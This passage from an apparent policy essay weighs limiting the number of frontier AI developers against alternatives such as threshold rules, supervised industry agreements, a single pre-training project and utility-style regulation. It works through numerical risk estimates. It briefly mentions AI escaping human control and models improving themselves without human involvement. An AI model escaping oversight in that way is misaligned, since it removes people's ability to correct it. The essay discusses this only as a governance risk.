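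A single organisation could deliberately fund several approaches, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggested with their network of laboratories. But its leaders would choose which ones to fund, and they might cancel the one they understood least. People who disagree with their leaders can also leave and start a new organisation, if the law allows it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they objected to OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. An entry limit adopted in 2020 would have kept out Anthropic, which later made the most prominent call for a slowdown.

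Licensing rules could unintentionally have a similar effect. Frazier warns that regulation can lock in existing designs and tests, even when newer ones would be safer. If an authority tested applicants only with methods made for language models, a company with a fundamentally different and perhaps safer design might have no way to pass.

### Who would check the claims?

Developers make claims about the safety of their own models, and rivals are among the few people with the skill to test those claims. Suppose a developer's safety case contains a mistake that each competent reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of finding. The chance that at least one reviewer finds it is 64 per cent with two independent reviewers and 98 per cent with eight. If shared blind spots mean that half the time the reviewers all find the mistake or all miss it together, and they work independently otherwise, these chances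 fall to 52 and 69 per cent.

Rivals have a commercial reason to look for each other's mistakes, but also to exaggerate them. They see little of each other's unreleased models, and even the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models left these out. Rivalry is therefore a useful check on released products but a poor one on what happens inside a company, where the most dangerous work may take place. With only one developer, released products would lose that check, and the public would depend on evaluators from outside the industry, who may have learned their methods from that developer.

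Similar models can also fail together after release. Corrigan cites the July 2024 outage, when a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. If most of the economy ran on one developer's model, a single flaw could have the same effect on a much larger scale. With several models in use, some services would keep working, unless the developers had all made the same mistake.

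## Could the same safety be had without limiting the number?

Supporters of an entry limit want developers to race less and make fewer dangerous mistakes. A government could also pursue these goals by binding every large developer to the same rules, or by supervising an agreement that anyone may join. It could restrict only one stage of the work, or accept a small number of developers and regulate them like electricity companies. Some of these designs would make an entry limit unnecessary, while others include one.

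### Rules for every developer above a threshold

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed up the September essay with principles for a US law. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and a hostile opinion piece, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), describe the same five elements:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
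2. Government agencies or licensed testers check models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government may block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve its next ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
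5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks any model that crosses one without matching safety measures.

Rules like these directly limit how far developers can cut safety to win the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the runner-up could overtake the leader by dropping its precautions. If inspectors enforce a minimum safety level m, the runner-up can't go below m, so at an enmity of 1 the leader can maintain a safety level of m + Δ instead of Δ, where Δ is its lead in capability. With nine teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and 1, Δ averages 0.1, so a minimum of 0.5 would cut the risk of disaster from 90 to 40 per cent. Reducing the nine teams to two without such a rule would cut it only to 67 per cent.

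The result assumes that inspectors can measure precautions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the principles but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. thezvi adds that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have secrets to protect. For example, according to Diario TI, METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, reported that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed over the past year, mostly thanks to its own AI, but the company concealed much of the evidence for commercial reasons. A sole developer would have fewer such secrets to keep from rivals, which modestly favours an entry limit.

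### How much would a waiting period slow the race?

The fourth principle targets what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. He expects AI may be capable of this soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the principle for itself.

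The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly short. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, these waits would delay that by 84 days, even if all capabilities research stops during each one. On the same assumptions, the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

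Research would continue during the wait, though, because the developer could still use its previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/k) days. A 90-day wait causes a delay of 45 days when k is 2 and 81 days when k is 10. The rule has little effect while AI speeds up research only a little, and its effect grows as self-improvement speeds up.

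It would probably help newcomers. A follower whose new model only matches the leaders' models has not created one with significantly greater capabilities, so the follower might not have to wait.

The plan would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six waits of 90 days could use up that whole lead, unless export controls also slowed the Chinese developers. This is a serious weakness, but an American entry limit has the same one.

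### Would the rules still favour large companies?

Amodei says the rules would apply only to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air replies that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. The critic puts today's frontier at about 10²⁷, while laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. At the growth rate Korinek and Vipra reported, a factor of 4.1 a year, the frontier rises a hundredfold in a little over three years. Any fixed threshold will therefore come to cover smaller companies unless someone keeps raising it.

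A second test, based on revenue or spending, can protect those companies. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covered only developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. A newcomer could then train a large model without the heavy duties, even if it was careless.

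Fixed costs favour large companies only if each company pays its own. If proper evaluation cost each of nine developers $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 4 per cent of it on evaluation. If the nine had combined revenue of $200 billion and shared the $180 million total in proportion to revenue, that company would pay $450,000. American bank supervisors already charge larger banks higher fees.

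Delay is harder to share out. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said in August that such a system would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). If nine developers each submitted two models a year and the agency could test twelve, six would be left waiting each year. The agency would have to choose which developers to delay, and a new company with no record would be easy to pick.

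State laws add another cost, because several different rules are more expensive for a newcomer than one national rule. Tam explains that California's law is already in force, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Congress has passed none of the federal bills. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when Democrats take over both houses in January, although the White House may resist.

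Safety rules that apply to every developer remove the argument that entry must be limited to prevent racing, to the extent that inspectors can measure what the rules require. An outdated threshold, flat fees or a slow agency turns these rules into a hidden limit on entry, but lawmakers can fix all three without weakening the safety standard.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban that applied to every developer would not require limiting their number, but it would require inspectors who could tell when a model was about to become superintelligent.

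### A supervised agreement that anyone may join

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a plan based on standards that companies agree on among themselves, with no specific role for government. Diario TI contrasts this with Amodei's call for mandatory compliance, as in aviation.

An agreement under government supervision falls between the two. The government would publish the terms, admit any developer that accepted them and check compliance. The agreement would expire on a fixed date unless the government renewed it. Its legal basis might be the Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements, if a court accepted that use of the Act.

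Such an agreement could get companies to do what they won't do alone. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 days unless it has guarantees that its competitors will too. Supervision also makes the number of members less important than it is in a cartel, which has to punish cheating itself. If the government catches a violation with probability d, a fine greater than the gain divided by d deters it, however many members there are. A fine comes too late, though, if the violation lets a company win the race for good, so the supervisor would also need the power to stop a training run.

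The end date protects the public from a permanent cartel but weakens the agreement. If everyone knows that it ends on December 31, nobody fears retaliation for cheating in December. Members who expect cheating in December have no reason to comply in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Regular renewal with an uncertain outcome works better. Suppose the companies had to police the agreement themselves, and each quarter it had a 10 per cent chance of lapsing. At 10 per cent annual interest, the condition from Ivaldi and colleagues would hold for up to eight members, or up to four if the chance of lapsing were 20 per cent. Where self-interest was not enough to prevent cheating, government penalties would have to make up the difference.

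An open agreement is good for newcomers, who can join on the same terms as the leaders or stay out and catch up. Because companies can stay out, the agreement removes the need for an entry limit only if the closest rivals join. The government would be tempted to pressure them by reserving chips for members. This would not create a hidden entry limit as long as the government wrote the terms and a small developer could meet them. If existing members wrote the terms or voted on applicants, the agreement would be an entry limit in practice. The supervisor would also learn every member's plans, so the agreement would increase the government's power while spreading power among the companies.

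### One project for the largest training runs

A comment under Davidson and Hadshar's essay suggests limiting the number of developers at only one stage of frontier training. In pre-training, a model first learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In post-training, the developer then has the model practise tasks and teaches it how to behave.

Under the proposal, a single Western project would do all frontier pre-training and assess the models for catastrophic risks. Only the project could increase the effective computing power behind pre-training. It would do only the post-training it needed for pre-training and risk assessment, including making AI agents to help with its research. More than five private companies would adapt the models, turn them into products, sell access to them and test them for particular uses. The project would be banned from doing any of this.

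The commenter argues that Western developers would no longer race at the most expensive stage, and that the project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. The commenter concedes that a race between countries could continue, and that someone still has to work out whether the project's power could be limited.

The race might move to post-training, which includes practice on checkable problems, the most important way of improving AI today according to Goldstein and Salib. Five companies starting from the same AI model would be very close together, which is the dangerous situation in models of AI races. To prevent this, the government would have to cap the computing power for post-training too, and the private companies would then have much less to compete on.

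The project must also decide who holds the parameters. If it gives copies to six companies, and each of the seven holders has a 5 per cent chance each year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 30 per cent a year. The project could keep the risk at 5 per cent by holding the only copy and letting the companies work on its computers. But it could then watch all the companies, and any company it cut off would have no product.

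The project would also have sole use of its research agents, which are good at building AI. That is an example of the exclusive access that Forethought fears, and a ban on selling products would not prevent it.

Newcomers would do quite well under this proposal, because a company that wanted to build on a frontier model would pay for access instead of spending $1 billion or more on training. But anyone who thought the project's basic design was unsafe could not build an alternative. The proposal openly limits the number of frontier developers to one, and its merit is that the limit applies to only part of the industry.

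### Treating a few developers as public utilities

A government could instead accept that few developers will remain and regulate them like electricity or telephone companies. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think that AI resembles a natural monopoly. As Goldstein and Salib summarise them, they want the government to consider several measures:

- regulating AI companies' prices and products
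- financing competitors or a public alternative
- requiring democratic governance

They argue that a government that waits will face a stronger monopolist, better able to resist regulation.

Price rules might slow the race, although their usual purpose is to protect customers. In Gan's model, most of the extra risk from racing comes from the commercial prize, and a cap on profits shrinks the prize. A cap would do this whether there were three developers or nine. The part of utility regulation that helps safety therefore doesn't depend on having few developers.

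If developers were regulated like utilities, the way their profits were limited could undo the safety benefit. Regulators have traditionally let a utility earn back its running costs plus a fair return on its capital. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a company invests too much if the permitted return exceeds what its capital costs. If a developer borrowed at 8 per cent and could earn 10, every extra $1 billion of data centres would bring it $20 million a year. The rule would reward it for building the computing power that people worried about races want to limit. A fixed maximum price avoids this, but the developer can then raise its profits by cutting costs, including spending on safety work.

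Regulated prices would also go out of date quickly. If costs kept falling as fast as OpenAI's did after GPT-4, a price set at cost in January would be about four and a half times cost by December. Goldstein and Salib think such price and quality rules would be especially harmful to innovation, and they recommend doing nothing about market power for now. A safety advocate who wants slower capability research might see the harm to innovation as a reason to adopt the rules.

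Duties to give customers access to models, like the access duties once attached to some nuclear licences, would protect the companies that build applications. They conflict with safety when a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, as Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be. The law would need an exception for such models, and a developer could use the exception to refuse customers it disliked.

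Periodic review may be the most useful of the three. A developer whose licence came up for renewal every five years could lose its protected profits for poor safety work, which would give it something like the charter value that made banks careful. But if there were only three licensed developers and no other company could take over a licence, the threat of losing it would not be credible.

Treating developers as utilities therefore assumes that entry is limited or that the market has shrunk by itself, and it reduces the resulting harm to customers. It does much less to limit the developers' political power, because a company whose profits depend on a regulator has a strong incentive to influence it.

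| Design | Racing | Newcomers | Power | Does it remove the reason for an entry limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry limit | Falls mainly when one or two remain | Shut out | Held by the few that remain | Not applicable |
| Rules above a threshold | Falls as far as inspectors can measure safety | Can enter, at some cost | Spread among companies, with a strong agency | Largely, if costs and delays stay low |
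| Supervised agreement | Falls among members while it lasts | Can join or stay out | Spread among companies, with a well-informed government | Only if close rivals join |
| Single pre-training project | May move to post-training | Shut out of one stage | One supplier for the whole industry | No, it limits entry at that stage |
| Public utilities | Falls if price rules shrink the prize | Mostly shut out | Less over customers, still strong in politics | No, except for the cap on profits |

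### When a small number still helps

All these designs rely on inspectors, who may be too scarce. Suppose there are enough experts to watch three developers closely. With nine developers, random checks would leave each one unwatched two-thirds of the time. To deter a company from skipping a test when doing so would gain it $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion. That should deter a company rich enough to pay it, but not a start-up worth $500 million, which could lose only what it has. A fine also can't undo a disaster. Capping the number of developers at three would let the inspectors watch all of them closely.

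An entry limit also makes inspection easier, because it is easier to find out whether a company is doing a very large training run than whether it is doing one carefully. If only three companies have permission, a run of that size by any other company is a violation, and nobody has to judge its safety tests. This helps only with large runs, and only until governments have trained more inspectors.

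The number of independent experts is disputed. Hot Air claims that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has the necessary expertise. If that is right, a cap would leave the same small group of experts with fewer developers to cover, but it would not settle the doubts about their independence from Anthropic.

In the other case, one careless developer can cause a disaster that the others can't contain. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing one, independently of the rest. With n developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ in a year and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ⁿ in ten years.

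| Developers | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |

If all the developers had the same outcome in half of all years, the yearly figures would be 3 per cent for two developers and 8.5 per cent for eight.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. If eight developers each had a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster, rules that cut each one's chance to 0.5 per cent would reduce the combined risk about as much as removing six of them. Two protected developers that grew complacent would be as dangerous as the original eight if their yearly chance rose to about 7.8 per cent each. Even with good rules, an entry limit would add some safety, since going from eight developers to two at 0.5 per cent each would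 lower the combined yearly risk from 3.9 to 1 per cent.

Real developers differ in how careful they are, and this affects the comparison most. Suppose seven of the eight each have a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent and one has 10 per cent. Their combined risk is 13 per cent. Inspectors who could identify the careless developer and shut it down would reduce this to 3.4 per cent and keep the other seven. A government that couldn't tell them apart, and kept two of the eight at random, would also get 3.4 per cent on average. An entry limit can thus match inspection without anyone knowing which developer is careless, but it removes six developers instead of one. However, a government would be more likely to keep the two largest than to choose at random, and if the careless developer was one of them, the risk would still be over 10 per cent.
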